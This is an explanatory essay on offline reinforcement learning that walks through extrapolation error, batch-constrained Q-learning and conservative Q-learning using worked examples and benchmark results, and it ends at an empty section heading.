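# Pessimism toward unsupported actions in offline reinforcement learning, and what it shows about safety by avoiding the unfamiliar

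## Learning from a fixed record and the problem of untried actions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions that earn as much reward as possible, usually by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent cannot try actions as it learns. It must learn how to act only from a fixed record of what some earlier decision-maker did and what followed.

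Researchers study offline learning because most settings lack the simulators that let programs make mistakes safely in games like chess and Go. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, argue that most real problems are offline, because experiments in the real environment are often unsafe, illegal or costly. A hospital may hold years of intensive-care records, but nobody would let a program test unusual doses on patients.

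One simple safety rule in this setting is to let the system do only what it has seen done. A system that follows this rule avoids actions whose consequences nobody has observed. But it also inherits the limits of whoever made the record, including their bad habits, and has no guidance in situations they never met. Whether the rule is worth following depends on how much untried actions harm a learner, and that harm turns out to be large and rather specific.

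### States, values and the Bellman update

At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward (a number) and arrives in a next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. If the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, this is a Markov decision process, the standard model in the field. Later rewards usually count for less, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The return is the discounted sum of all future rewards. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards.

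Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, include a toy problem with two states and two actions that one can work by hand. Dress it up as a delivery robot. The robot is either at the depot or at the shop, and it can either deliver or go back. Delivering from the depot pays 1 and leaves the robot at the shop. Going back from the shop pays nothing and returns it to the depot. The other two combinations, delivering at the shop and going back at the depot, pay nothing and leave the robot where it is. The best policy obviously alternates, and with γ = 0.9 its values satisfy two equations:

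Q(depot, deliver) = 1 + 0.9 × Q(shop, go back)

Q(shop, go back) = 0 + 0.9 × Q(depot, deliver)

The solution is about 5.26 for the first and 4.74 for the second. An agent that doesn't know how the world works can reach the same numbers with the Bellman update, which it applies to each observed step:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ × (the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′ in the next state s′)

All estimates start at zero. The first delivery sets Q(depot, deliver) to 1, and going back then sets Q(shop, go back) to 0.9. The next delivery raises Q(depot, deliver) to 1.81, and further trips raise it toward 5.26. This method is called Q-learning. It computes each new estimate partly from an older one, which is called bootstrapping.

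Q-learning is an off-policy method, which Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, defines as one that learns about one policy from data that a different policy generated. In theory, Q-learning should therefore suit a fixed record, since it should not matter who drove the robot.

Real problems have far too many states for a table of values, so a neural network estimates the value of each action in each state. Training adjusts the network until its estimates match the right-hand side of the update on the recorded steps. But the network also produces estimates for state-action pairs it never trained on.

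### What a record covers

The record, or dataset, is a list of transitions, each made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The behaviour policy is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the dataset. The support of the data is the set of state-action pairs that can arise under the behaviour policy (in a small finite problem, the pairs that appear in the dataset). An unsupported action is one that rarely or never appears in the dataset for the given state.

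Coverage is the degree to which the data represent what a policy would do. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, gives the usual measure, which is the largest ratio, across all state-action pairs, of the probability that the policy visits a pair to the probability that the data contain it. Suppose the robot's log contains only deliveries from the depot and returns from the shop, in equal numbers. The policy that alternates between them has a ratio of 1, which is perfect coverage. A policy that delivers in both places has an infinite ratio because it spends its time on a pair with zero probability in the log. Steier (2025) notes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that when the ratio is infinite for the policy one hopes to match, reliable improvement is impossible without further assumptions.

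No realistic dataset can cover every policy in a game like Go, where almost every state-action pair can be reached by some policy. Theorists therefore often require only that the data cover one good policy. Even this requirement can fail, as in Che's example of driving data, which cover only what human drivers do. The missing part can't be inferred from the rest, because knowing the return of one policy doesn't in general reveal the return of another. If the data contain no path to high reward, no algorithm is guaranteed to find one.

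The simplest way to stay close to the record is behaviour cloning, which ignores rewards and uses ordinary supervised learning to train a model to predict the recorded action from each recorded state. Cloning gives the best policy at once on the robot's log, but only random driving on a log of random driving. Its errors can also build up over a sequence of actions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a small copying error takes the agent off the demonstrated path, where its next prediction is likely to be worse, and the errors cascade. Offline reinforcement learning is appealing because it uses the rewards, so it might separate the good recorded actions from the bad ones.

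### Why the guesses win

The robot's log of perfect behaviour never shows it delivering at the shop, so any value for that pair is a guess. Fujimoto and colleagues applied kernel-based reinforcement learning to this case. This older method estimates the value of an action by averaging over the recorded states in which it was taken. The log contains one example of each action, so the method values "deliver" at 5.26 and "go back" at 4.74 in every state. The resulting robot makes one delivery, earns 1, and then stays at the shop for ever, choosing "deliver" and earning nothing more.

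This is extrapolation error, the error in an estimated value that comes from guessing about pairs missing from the data. In Q-learning, the guess affects training as well as the final choice. The update for a delivery from the depot uses the largest estimated value at the shop, which is now the guess for "deliver". If the guess always equals the estimated value x of delivering at the depot, the update becomes x ← 1 + 0.9x, which settles at 10, nearly twice what any policy can earn. If the network's guess at the shop is a fifth higher than x, the update becomes x ← 1 + 1.08x, and the estimate grows by at least 8 per cent a round for as long as training lasts.

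Guesses can be too low as well as too high, but the errors don't cancel, because the update uses the largest guess. If ten untried actions are all truly worth 5 and the guesses are scattered evenly between 4 and 6, the largest guess will be about 5.8 on average. The update then passes this overestimate back to earlier states, including states that the data cover well.

An agent that can act can correct this error by trying the action. Suppose the robot keeps a separate entry for each pair and tries delivering at the shop. Two failed attempts lower the estimate from 5.26 to 4.26, below the 4.74 for going back, and the robot leaves. Fujimoto and colleagues note that such overestimates can even be useful online, since they draw the agent towards things it doesn't know. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that acting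 on an estimate corrects it if it is too high, and exploration corrects it if it is too low. Offline, the agent never tries anything, so the error stays and the updates keep building on it. Steier describes the difference in terms of coverage, which an online agent creates for itself and an offline agent gets from the fixed record.

### The Hopper experiment

Researchers did not fully appreciate this when deep Q-learning took off. The well-known algorithms were called "off-policy", but they normally trained on data they had recently gathered themselves, so the data stayed close to the current policy. In work that appeared in late 2018 and at a conference the following year, Fujimoto and colleagues tested what happened when the algorithms could not gather their own data.

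The main test bed was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must hop forward. The algorithm was DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a relative of Q-learning for actions that vary continuously, such as joint forces. DDPG can't compare every possible action, so it trains a second network to output the action to which the value network assigns the highest value. In each of three set-ups, a first DDPG agent supplied the data, and a second agent, starting from random weights, learned from that data without taking any actions of its own.

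- In the "final buffer" set-up, the first agent trained for a million steps with heavy random noise on its actions, and the second agent learned from everything it had stored. The noise was there to give wide coverage.
- In the "concurrent" set-up, both agents trained at the same time on the same stored data, while only the first one controlled the robot.
- In the "imitation" set-up, an already trained agent acted as the expert and recorded a million transitions.

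The second agent did markedly worse than the agent that produced its data in all three set-ups. In the concurrent set-up, there was a large gap in every run, even though the agents used the same algorithm and data and differed only in their starting weights and in which one chose the actions. Expert data didn't help either, because the second agent soon drifted to actions that the expert never took but that it estimated to have higher values. Its value estimates were unstable or diverged in all three set-ups, while those of the data-gathering agent in the concurrent set-up stayed steady.

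The agent still did poorly with the final buffer's diverse data, which suggests that diverse data can be insufficient when actions are continuous. In small problems, such data can be enough. On a pendulum and a two-joint arm, DDPG learned well from only 5,000 steps of purely random behaviour. Learning from a fixed record can therefore work, and the difficulty comes from actions missing from the record. The same paper's remedy was to choose only among actions resembling the recorded ones. Much later work has preferred pessimism, which means estimating values low, or restricting choices, where there is little data.

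Ostrovski and colleagues repeated the concurrent experiment on 57 Atari video games, using pairs of agents in which one chose the actions and the other learned passively from the resulting data. The passive agent generally failed again. Their follow-up experiments suggest that the maximum doesn't fully explain this failure. When they trained the passive agent on targets computed entirely by the active one, its overestimation vanished, yet it still failed in all but the easiest games. They concluded that bootstrapping amplifies the failure without causing it. Their evidence suggests that the underlying cause is a flexible network that extrapolates badly from a fixed set of data, combined with an agent that acts on the result. In a harsher test, they copied a trained agent exactly, froze the original, and went on training the copy on the original's behaviour. The copy's performance collapsed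 in all but the easiest games.

They also found that when 10 to 20 per cent of the passive agent's training data came from its own actions, the gap shrank substantially, and when half did, it disappeared. A modest amount of trying things out helps a great deal, and a safety rule against untried actions gives up that benefit.

The problem exposed by the Hopper experiment has outlasted the algorithms involved. In *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025), the recorded actions averaged 60 to 80 per cent of the maximum size, while the actions that the value network rated highest were almost always at the edge of the allowed range. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still starts from the same diagnosis, that training the policy inevitably requires estimating the values of unfamiliar actions, and the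 errors accumulate.

### Untried or forbidden

In all of this an untried action is a problem because its value is unknown. A neighbouring line of research gives the gap in the data a stronger reading. It starts from the constrained Markov decision process, a decision problem with one or more costs alongside the reward. The agent maximises expected return subject to a limit on each expected total cost:

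maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ε

Here c is the cost and ε is the limit. If costs are never negative, a limit of zero makes the constraint hard, meaning the agent must never incur any cost. A limit above zero makes it soft, so the agent may occasionally incur a cost as long as the average stays within the limit.

Often nobody has written the constraint down. Constraint inference uses demonstrations of permitted behaviour to try to work out which states, actions or features are forbidden. These methods commonly assume that the reward is known. Liu and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a grid in which an expert travels from a start to a goal by a roundabout route. The algorithm first computes the best path without constraints, which is the direct one. The expert didn't go that way, so the algorithm marks the region the direct path crossed as forbidden, computes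 a new best path, and repeats until its path matches the expert's.

Many different constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Forbidding everything the expert didn't visit always explains them, but that constraint is useless. A common solution is to look for minimal constraints, the smallest set of prohibitions that still explains what the expert did.

Researchers in both fields have to decide what it means when an action is missing from the data. The action may be dangerous or pointless, or nobody may have got round to trying it. Constraint inference has a little more to work with, because it assumes that the demonstrator was pursuing a known reward. If the demonstrator goes around a patch of floor when a straight line would have given a higher reward, that is some reason to think the patch is off limits. Their absence from the far corners of the room isn't similar evidence, because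 they had no reason to go there.

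## Batch-constrained Q-learning: choosing only among recorded actions

The strictest response to the Hopper failure is to forbid every action that is not in the data. Fujimoto and colleagues named this batch-constrained learning. "Batch" is an older word for a fixed dataset.

### A maximum over recorded actions

Batch-constrained Q-learning keeps the ordinary update but takes the maximum only over actions recorded in the next state:

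Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ × (the largest Q(s′, a′) over the actions a′ recorded in s′)]

Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far each update moves the old estimate towards the new one. After training, the agent takes the highest-valued recorded action in each state.

Suppose a dataset holds two records and later rewards count in full (γ = 1). In the first, the agent goes from state S to state M for a reward of 3, then leaves M by the left door, which gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode. In the second, the agent goes from T to M for a reward of 0, then leaves by the right door for a reward of 5. The updates give the left door a value of 0 and the right door a value of 5, so the step from S to M is worth 3 + 5 = 8. Starting from S, the trained agent goes to M, takes the right door and gets a total reward of 8, although the two records total only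 3 and 5. A cloned policy would use each door half the time and average 5.5 from S.

Researchers call this joining of parts of different records "stitching". It lets an agent that takes only recorded actions do better than any single record, as long as the records share a state.

Suppose S also offers an action that nobody took. If it is truly worth 20, the restricted agent will never find out and will settle for 8, and Rawat notes that more data from the same behaviour policy would not help. But suppose the untried action is worth 0 and a network values it at 30. Ordinary Q-learning takes it and earns nothing, while the restricted agent still earns 8. The dataset is identical in both cases, but excluding the action loses 12 in the first and gains 8 in the second.

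### What the theorems prove

Fujimoto and colleagues first show that ordinary Q-learning, trained on a fixed dataset with a separate table entry for each state-action pair, learns the correct values for a slightly different problem. In that problem, recorded pairs lead to next states with their recorded frequencies, and every unrecorded pair ends the episode and gives a reward equal to the starting value the programmer chose for it. An unrecorded action that starts at 30 therefore stays at 30.

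Their main results concern deterministic problems, where an action in a given state always has the same outcome. In these problems, the data give the exact value of a policy, whatever the rewards are, if and only if they include every state-action pair the policy visits. This is because a single observation of a pair is enough to determine its outcome, while the outcome of an unobserved pair remains unknown.

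The guarantee also requires a coherent dataset, meaning that every next state in it also appears as a state in which an action was recorded, unless the episode ends there. Data collected as whole episodes meet this condition. Deleting the second step of both records in the example would leave M with no recorded actions to take the maximum over.

For a deterministic problem and a coherent dataset, batch-constrained Q-learning converges to the best policy that stays inside the data, under the usual conditions on the learning rate and repeated sampling of each transition. Repeating the recorded behaviour is one way of staying inside the data, so the learned policy is generally at least as good as the behaviour policy from any recorded state. But it may do worse if the behaviour policy takes an excellent action so rarely that the dataset missed it, because the learned policy can't use that action.

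When outcomes are partly random, the guarantee weakens. Exact evaluation then requires the recorded frequencies to equal the true probabilities, which can take unlimited data. If an action wins a prize one time in a hundred, and the only recorded attempt won, the rule permits the action and values it as a certain win. The rule excludes actions that were never recorded, but it does not discount an action's value for having been recorded only once.

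### The deep version

A robot with continuous joint positions and forces never encounters exactly the same state twice, so for almost every state the data contains no recorded actions. The deep version, which Fujimoto and colleagues call BCQ, instead uses a model of which actions the data would probably contain for a given state. It chooses an action in four steps.

1. A generative model proposes ten actions for the current state. The model is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress recorded actions into short random codes and to rebuild them. Fed a state and a fresh random code, it outputs an action similar to those recorded in similar states. Fujimoto and colleagues also clip the codes to a narrow range, so that the model seldom produces anything exotic.
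2. A perturbation network adjusts each proposal by at most Φ in the direction of higher estimated value.
3. A value network scores the ten adjusted actions.
4. The agent takes the one with the highest score.

Training computes the maximum in the update over the same proposals, but with two value networks instead of one. For each proposal, the algorithm adds 0.75 times the lower estimate to 0.25 times the higher. If the networks estimate 6 and 10, the result is 7, and if both estimate 10, it is 10. Two separately initialised networks tend to disagree where there is little data, so the formula lowers the value of actions that lead to unfamiliar states, which restricting actions would not do by itself.

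The number of proposals, n, and the size of the adjustment, Φ, control how widely the agent can search for actions. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, the agent takes whatever action the generative model proposes, which is behaviour cloning. As n approaches infinity and Φ grows to cover the whole action range, BCQ becomes ordinary Q-learning over all actions. When Fujimoto and colleagues raised Φ on expert data, performance fell and the value estimates became less stable.

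### Robots and Atari games

The main tests used three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d) in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Three of the four tasks reused the set-ups from the Hopper experiment (the final buffer, concurrent training and imitation of an expert). In the fourth, "imperfect demonstrations", an expert recorded 100,000 transitions but acted at random 30 per cent of the time and had noise added to its other actions.

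BCQ was the only algorithm that matched or beat the behaviour policy on all four tasks, and it used the same settings throughout. Plain cloning did best on the imitation task, as expected with clean expert data. The task with imperfect demonstrations is more informative, because BCQ picked out the expert's actions and did much better than the noisy demonstrator, while cloning and the standard deep algorithms did poorly. With slightly different settings, however, BCQ's value estimates sometimes became unstable on HalfCheetah late in concurrent training.

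Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, then built a simpler version for Atari games, where the player has only a handful of actions. A network trained to imitate the recorded actions estimates the probability of each action, and the agent ignores any action whose probability is less than τ times that of the most likely action. Setting τ to 0 gives Q-learning and setting it to 1 gives imitation; they used 0.3. If the network gives three actions probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, their ratios to the highest are 1, 0.5 and 0.17, so the agent ignores the third action even though it may occur thousands of times in the data.

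One partly trained agent, with its learning frozen, generated 10 million transitions for each of nine games. To add variety, it acted at random 20 per cent of the time in most episodes. The discrete version beat every other offline method on all nine games. But on most games it did no more than match the behaviour policy with the random actions removed, and the paper describes the result as closer to "robust imitation" than to true offline reinforcement learning.

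The likely reason is how the benchmark's data was collected. Averaged over episodes, the agent acted at random about 16 per cent of the time. In a game with six actions, the agent's preferred action therefore accounts for about 87 per cent of the data in a given state, and each of the other five for under 3 per cent. The ratio between them is about 0.03, a tenth of the threshold. With a perfectly accurate cloned network, the filter would remove every action except the preferred one, leaving nothing for the value estimates to decide. It would also remove the only exploration in the dataset, which came from the random actions.

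Standard algorithms can do well without a constraint when the data are varied. Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues had earlier trained them on 50 million transitions from an agent's entire learning history and reached scores comparable to online training. The same algorithms did badly on the single-policy data.

### Matching frequencies or staying within the support

An agent can stay close to the data by taking each action roughly as often as the behaviour policy did, or by taking only actions within that policy's support, meaning those it might have taken, at any frequency. Suppose the behaviour policy picks evenly among ten actions, one of which gives a reward of 10 and the rest nothing. An agent that matches these frequencies gets an average reward of 1. If it only has to stay within the support, it can take the good action every time and get 10, without guessing the value of any untried action.

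Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, argued for the support version and gave a bound that shows what is at stake. In simplified form, the average gap between the learned values and the best possible ones is at most

γ/(1 − γ)² × [C × δ + ((1 − γ)/γ) × L]

Here δ is the error of a single update, C measures how far the permitted policies can differ from the data, and L is the loss from excluding the best policy. Permitting more policies raises C and lowers L. Kumar and colleagues propose permitting every policy that avoids actions whose probability under the behaviour policy is below a small threshold. This keeps C bounded and usually makes L much smaller than frequency matching would.

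Their algorithm, BEAR, approximates this by comparing a few actions from the data (four or five work best) with a few from the learned policy. With so few samples, the result depends mostly on whether the policy's actions fall where the data lie, and very little on how often each action occurs. BEAR clearly beat BCQ on data from a half-trained policy, where BCQ's scores were often close to those of plain cloning. BCQ also failed on data from a random policy, where unconstrained learning often did well because random behaviour leaves few actions unsupported.

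Kumar and colleagues therefore class BCQ as a frequency-matching method, while *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) classes it as a support method. Each is partly right. The tabular rule considers only whether an action was recorded, but the deep version chooses among ten proposals from a model that proposes actions about as often as they occur in the data. If a good action requires each of six joints to push in the right direction, a random proposal qualifies one time in 64, and ten proposals include such an action only about 15 per cent of the time. With few proposals the agent stays near the data's frequencies, and it would need very many to choose as freely as the tabular rule allows.

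A common compromise is to maximise value minus a penalty for differing from the behaviour policy. In the form that Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026), in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, set out, the ideal policy gives each action a probability proportional to

(its probability under the behaviour policy) × exp(β × Q)

where β controls how much value counts. Take two actions, one worth 0 that makes up 99 per cent of the data, and one worth 5 that makes up 1 per cent. With β = 0.1, the policy takes the better action about 1.6 per cent of the time. With β = 1 it does so 60 per cent of the time, and with β = 2 more than 99 per cent. An action with zero probability in the data stays at zero for any β.

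Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, went for the simplest version of such a pull. Their method, TD3+BC, takes TD3, a refinement of DDPG, and adds a single cloning term, so that the policy π maximises

λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where a is the recorded action and λ sets the balance. It matched the best existing method in 39 minutes of training, against more than two hours for that method. But a squared distance is a crude idea of closeness. If half the records steer left (−1) and half steer right (+1) around an obstacle, the cloning term is smallest at 0, straight ahead, which no record contains. A term meant to keep the agent near the data can pull it towards an unsupported action.

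Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Constraint Conflict in Offline RL*, treat this as a general problem with data from several behaviour policies. Their method gives more weight to recorded actions near the agent's current choice, so that the agent commits to one side. On mixed-quality Hopper data, it scored 102, compared with 61 for TD3+BC.

Frequency matching limits improvement even when it works as intended. Mao and colleagues prove that if the learned policy stays within a distance ε of the behaviour policy, its return can exceed the behaviour policy's by at most 2R/(1 − γ)² × √ε, where R is the largest reward. The bound is loose (at γ = 0.99 it exceeds any achievable return unless ε is tiny), but a poor behaviour policy does limit these methods, even when its data include excellent actions.

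### What has replaced it

Mao and colleagues also compared the early methods with later ones on standard datasets. Each score is scaled so that 100 is roughly expert level. The locomotion column sums the scores on 15 datasets from the three robots. The AntMaze column sums the scores on six mazes in which a four-legged robot can reach the goal only by joining parts of different records.

| Method | Restriction | Locomotion (of about 1,500) | AntMaze (of 600) |
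|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | Best of ten proposals | 968 | 143 |
| BEAR | Approximate support | 582 | 142 |
| TD3+BC | Pull towards the recorded action | 1,013 | 120 |
| IQL | Recorded actions only | 1,033 | 392 |
| ANQ | Small neighbourhoods of recorded actions | 1,195 | 442 |

BEAR's argument about support was sound, but the algorithm did far worse than BCQ on the locomotion tasks here. BCQ scored almost nothing in the four larger mazes, although its tabular form joins records perfectly. The theorems cover the tabular case, where two records share exactly the same state. In a maze with continuous positions, records only pass near each other, so joining them depends on how well the networks generalise.

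IQL (implicit Q-learning), which never evaluates an action outside the dataset, comes closest to the original tabular rule. It fits the value of a state by a regression that penalises underestimates much more than overestimates, so the result approaches the value of the best recorded action. ANQ, Mao and colleagues' own method, allows actions within a small distance of recorded ones, with more room around bad actions than around good ones. Its lead over IQL suggests that a total ban on unrecorded actions is slightly too strict.

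*Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that TD3+BC became the standard baseline, and improves on it by adding newer design choices. The larger change since then has been in how methods model recorded behaviour. According to Nahim and colleagues, older policies, built around a single most likely action, average over incompatible options, and two newer kinds of generator avoid this. Diffusion models turn random noise into an action over many small steps, often using 5 to 100 network evaluations per action. Flow matching learns a velocity field that carries the noise to an action more directly, usually in fewer steps.

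Recent methods still use BCQ's rule. *Value Flows* (2025) describes a method that clones the data with a flow model, samples several actions from the model and takes the one with the highest estimated value, which is BCQ's selection step without the perturbation. *Flow Q-Learning* (2025) trains its flow model purely by cloning, then trains a second, one-step policy to seek high value while staying close to the flow model. *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces the generator itself to one step but keeps a cloning term.

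*Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025) applies the same kind of constraint to short sequences of actions, then lets the agent keep learning in the real environment. One version averaged 38 across five groups of tasks after offline training, and 86 after a million further steps in the environment with the constraint at the same strength.

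## Conservative Q-learning: lowering the value of unrecorded actions

BCQ and its relatives limit which actions an agent may take. Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, allows every action but lowers the estimated value of those that appear rarely or never in the data. An agent that seeks high value then has little reason to choose such actions, though it still can if the estimated gain is large enough. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method a year after BEAR.

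CQL was attractive partly because, unlike BCQ, it needs no model of the behaviour policy. Such a model is hard to learn when the data come from several people or programs that behave differently. CQL also adds about 20 lines of code to a standard algorithm, so it is easy to implement.

### The objective

An ordinary value network trains on one goal, which is to match the right-hand side of the Bellman update (the Bellman target) on each recorded step. CQL adds two terms to that goal. The network minimises

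α × [average Q(s, a) for actions drawn from μ − average Q(s, a) for recorded actions] + ½ × average of (Q(s, a) − target)²

where all the averages run over states in the dataset.

- The average over μ pushes values down. Here μ is a policy that the designer picks, normally one close to what the agent currently wants to do, because overestimates do their damage on the actions the agent wants to take.
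- The average over recorded actions pushes values up, since it enters with a minus sign.
- The squared error ties the estimates to the rewards in the data.
- The number α, zero or more, sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty acts on an action's value only when μ takes that action more or less often than it appears in the data, because otherwise the push down and the push up cancel.

In the most common version, μ takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q). The push-down term then becomes the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over all actions, a smooth approximation of the maximum. For estimates of 1, 2 and 10, it is almost exactly 10, so nearly all of the term's effect is to lower the highest estimate. A robot with continuous joint forces has infinitely many actions to sum over, so Kumar and colleagues approximate the sum with ten random actions and ten from the current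 policy.

### The penalty in closed form

With a separate table entry for every state-action pair, the minimisation has an exact solution. Write b(a|s) for the probability of action a in state s under the behaviour policy. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

α μ(a|s) − α b(a|s) + b(a|s) × (Q(s, a) − target) = 0

and therefore

Q(s, a) = target − α × (μ(a|s) / b(a|s) − 1)

An action's value falls by 9α if μ takes it ten times as often as it appears in the data, and rises by α/2 if μ takes it half as often.

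For an action that the data never contain, the ratio is infinite. Kumar and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every action has some probability in every recorded state. In a table, an unrecorded action has no squared error to counter the penalty, so its value keeps falling as long as μ gives the action any weight. CQL then amounts to the ban in batch-constrained Q-learning. The effect is softer in a neural network because actions share weights, so the estimate for an unrecorded action can't fall far without lowering the estimates for similar recorded ones.

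### What the lower bound covers

In the Hopper experiment, estimated values ran far above the true ones. Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL instead underestimates values if α is large enough. With the push-down term alone, every estimate is at or below the true value. This is more conservative than necessary, since the agent only needs an estimate that isn't inflated for the policy it will follow. Adding the push-up term gives a weaker but tighter result, in which only the policy's overall value has to be an underestimate.

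The proof uses one piece of algebra. If μ is the learned policy π, the average penalty in a state is

Σ π(a|s) × (π(a|s)/b(a|s) − 1) = Σ (π(a|s) − b(a|s))² / b(a|s)

The right-hand side is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero when π matches the data and positive otherwise, so the penalty can lower the policy's estimated value and can never raise it. Over a whole sequence of decisions the result becomes

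estimated value ≤ true value − α × (discounted sum of the divergences along the way) + (allowance for sampling error)

Small divergences add up, so at γ = 0.99 and α = 1, a divergence of 0.1 in every state lowers the estimate by 10. Larger datasets need a smaller α because the allowance for sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of records. If the outcomes are known perfectly, any positive α is enough.

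Kumar and colleagues prove this for value functions stored as tables and extend the proof to linear models and one idealised class of networks, but not to ordinary deep networks. Even a valid lower bound can be too low to be useful, as an estimate of minus a million would be for almost any action.

They therefore compared estimated returns with actual ones on three Hopper datasets to see how low the estimates were. CQL's estimates were too low by 43, 11 and 7, or by 151, 23 and 157 without the push-up term. BEAR overestimated by 66, 1,399 and 4. Another common safeguard, which trains 20 value networks and uses the lowest estimate, overestimated by at least 2,470 on every dataset.

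A further test used data from a Hopper expert. BEAR restricts the policy but does not correct the value estimates, and its network gave some random actions higher values than the recorded ones. The gap widened during training, and the policy eventually got worse. CQL generally gave the recorded actions higher values, and its policy did not get worse. The bad estimates harmed BEAR's policy despite the restriction.

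### A choice between two actions

In an example problem with one state and one decision, action A gives a reward of 1.0 and action B gives 1.5. The data contain A 90 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent, so the recorded behaviour earns 1.05 on average. Both rewards are known exactly, so an agent with no penalty would take B every time.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the best policy under CQL's estimates is the one that maximises its return on the recorded data minus α times the chi-squared divergence. If p is the probability of taking B, the return is 1 + 0.5p and the divergence is (p − 0.1)²/0.1 + (p − 0.1)²/0.9, which simplifies to (p − 0.1)²/0.09. With α = 0.5 the agent maximises

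1 + 0.5p − 0.5 × (p − 0.1)²/0.09

The maximum is at p = 0.145. The policy increases the probability of choosing B from 10 per cent to 14.5 per cent, which raises the expected reward from 1.05 to about 1.07, although 1.5 was available. Other values of α give other compromises.

| α | How often the policy takes B | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.45% | 1.052 |
| 0.5 | 14.5% | 1.073 |
| 0.1 | 32.5% | 1.163 |
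| 0.025 or less | 100% | 1.5 |

Under the closed form, with α = 0.5 and p = 0.145, the estimate for B is 1.5 − 0.5 × (1.45 − 1) = 1.275, which is too low. The estimate for A is 1.0 − 0.5 × (0.95 − 1) = 1.025, which is too high, so the theorem can't guarantee an underestimate for every action. The policy's overall estimate is 1.061, just under its true value of 1.073. For a policy that always took B, the estimate would be 1.5 − 0.5 × 9 = −3.

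This calculation does not use the number of records. Even if B had been taken a hundred thousand times and its reward were known to four decimal places, the policy with α = 0.5 would still move only to 14.5 per cent. In this problem the penalty lowers an action's value for being unusual, however much is known about it. The theorem permits a smaller α when there are more data, but someone has to reduce it. Kumar and colleagues sketch a variant in which the penalty on each pair shrinks as the pair's count grows, though their experiments use the plain form.

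### The results in 2020

The main tests used D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets that had just been released. Scores are on the same scale as in the previous section's table. On data from a single policy, CQL was about as good as the best earlier method. For example, it scored 79 on Walker2d with data from a half-trained policy, against 81 for the leader. Its large gains came on mixed data. When the data combined random and expert behaviour, CQL scored 93 on HalfCheetah, 91 on Walker2d and 111 on Hopper. The best scores among the other methods, which included BEAR and plain cloning, were 53, 3 and 11.

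The maze results were similar. In the four medium and large AntMaze tasks, CQL scored between 15 and 61. Every other method scored zero on all four, except BEAR, which scored 8 on one. In a simulated kitchen where a robot arm must complete several jobs in a row, CQL scored 44 to 51 and cloning scored 34 to 48.

Results on a 24-joint robot hand were less convincing. With a small set of human demonstrations of twirling a pen, the better of two CQL versions scored 56 and cloning scored 34. With a larger set that included data from a cloned policy, cloning scored 57 and CQL scored 40. On most of the hand's other tasks, all methods scored below 10.

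CQL's advantage on Atari games was greatest when data were scarce. With 1 per cent of an online agent's experience, CQL scored 14,012 on Q*bert, while the better of two standard deep Q-learning methods scored 384. With 10 per cent, CQL still led on Pong, Breakout and Q*bert but was slightly behind on Seaquest and Asterix.

These scores made CQL a standard point of comparison, and later methods have outscored it. On the 15 locomotion datasets in the previous section's table, CQL totals about 1,010, level with TD3+BC and slightly below IQL, according to figures in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026).

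### Rare good actions

Many practical datasets look like the two-action problem, with a few good decisions among many poor ones. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021) tested CQL on such data in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*. For both Walker2d and HalfCheetah, they built five datasets of a million transitions each, mixing expert behaviour with 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90 per cent random behaviour. They trained CQL on each dataset with four random seeds, and its scores fell as the random share rose.

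The closed form predicts something like this. Suppose only the expert takes the good action in some state. If half the records there come from the expert, an agent that always takes the good action has a ratio of 2 and incurs a penalty of α. If a tenth come from the expert, the ratio is 10 and the penalty is 9α. The action is equally good in both cases, but in the second it has to beat the alternatives by a far larger margin.

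The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, however. The dataset stayed at a million transitions, so the number of expert transitions fell from 500,000 to 100,000 as the random share grew, and some of the decline may come from having less good data. The penalty also depends on the mix of actions in each state. A random Walker2d policy soon falls over and never reaches most of the expert's states, where the expert's action would still be the most common one in the data.

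### When conservative methods beat copying

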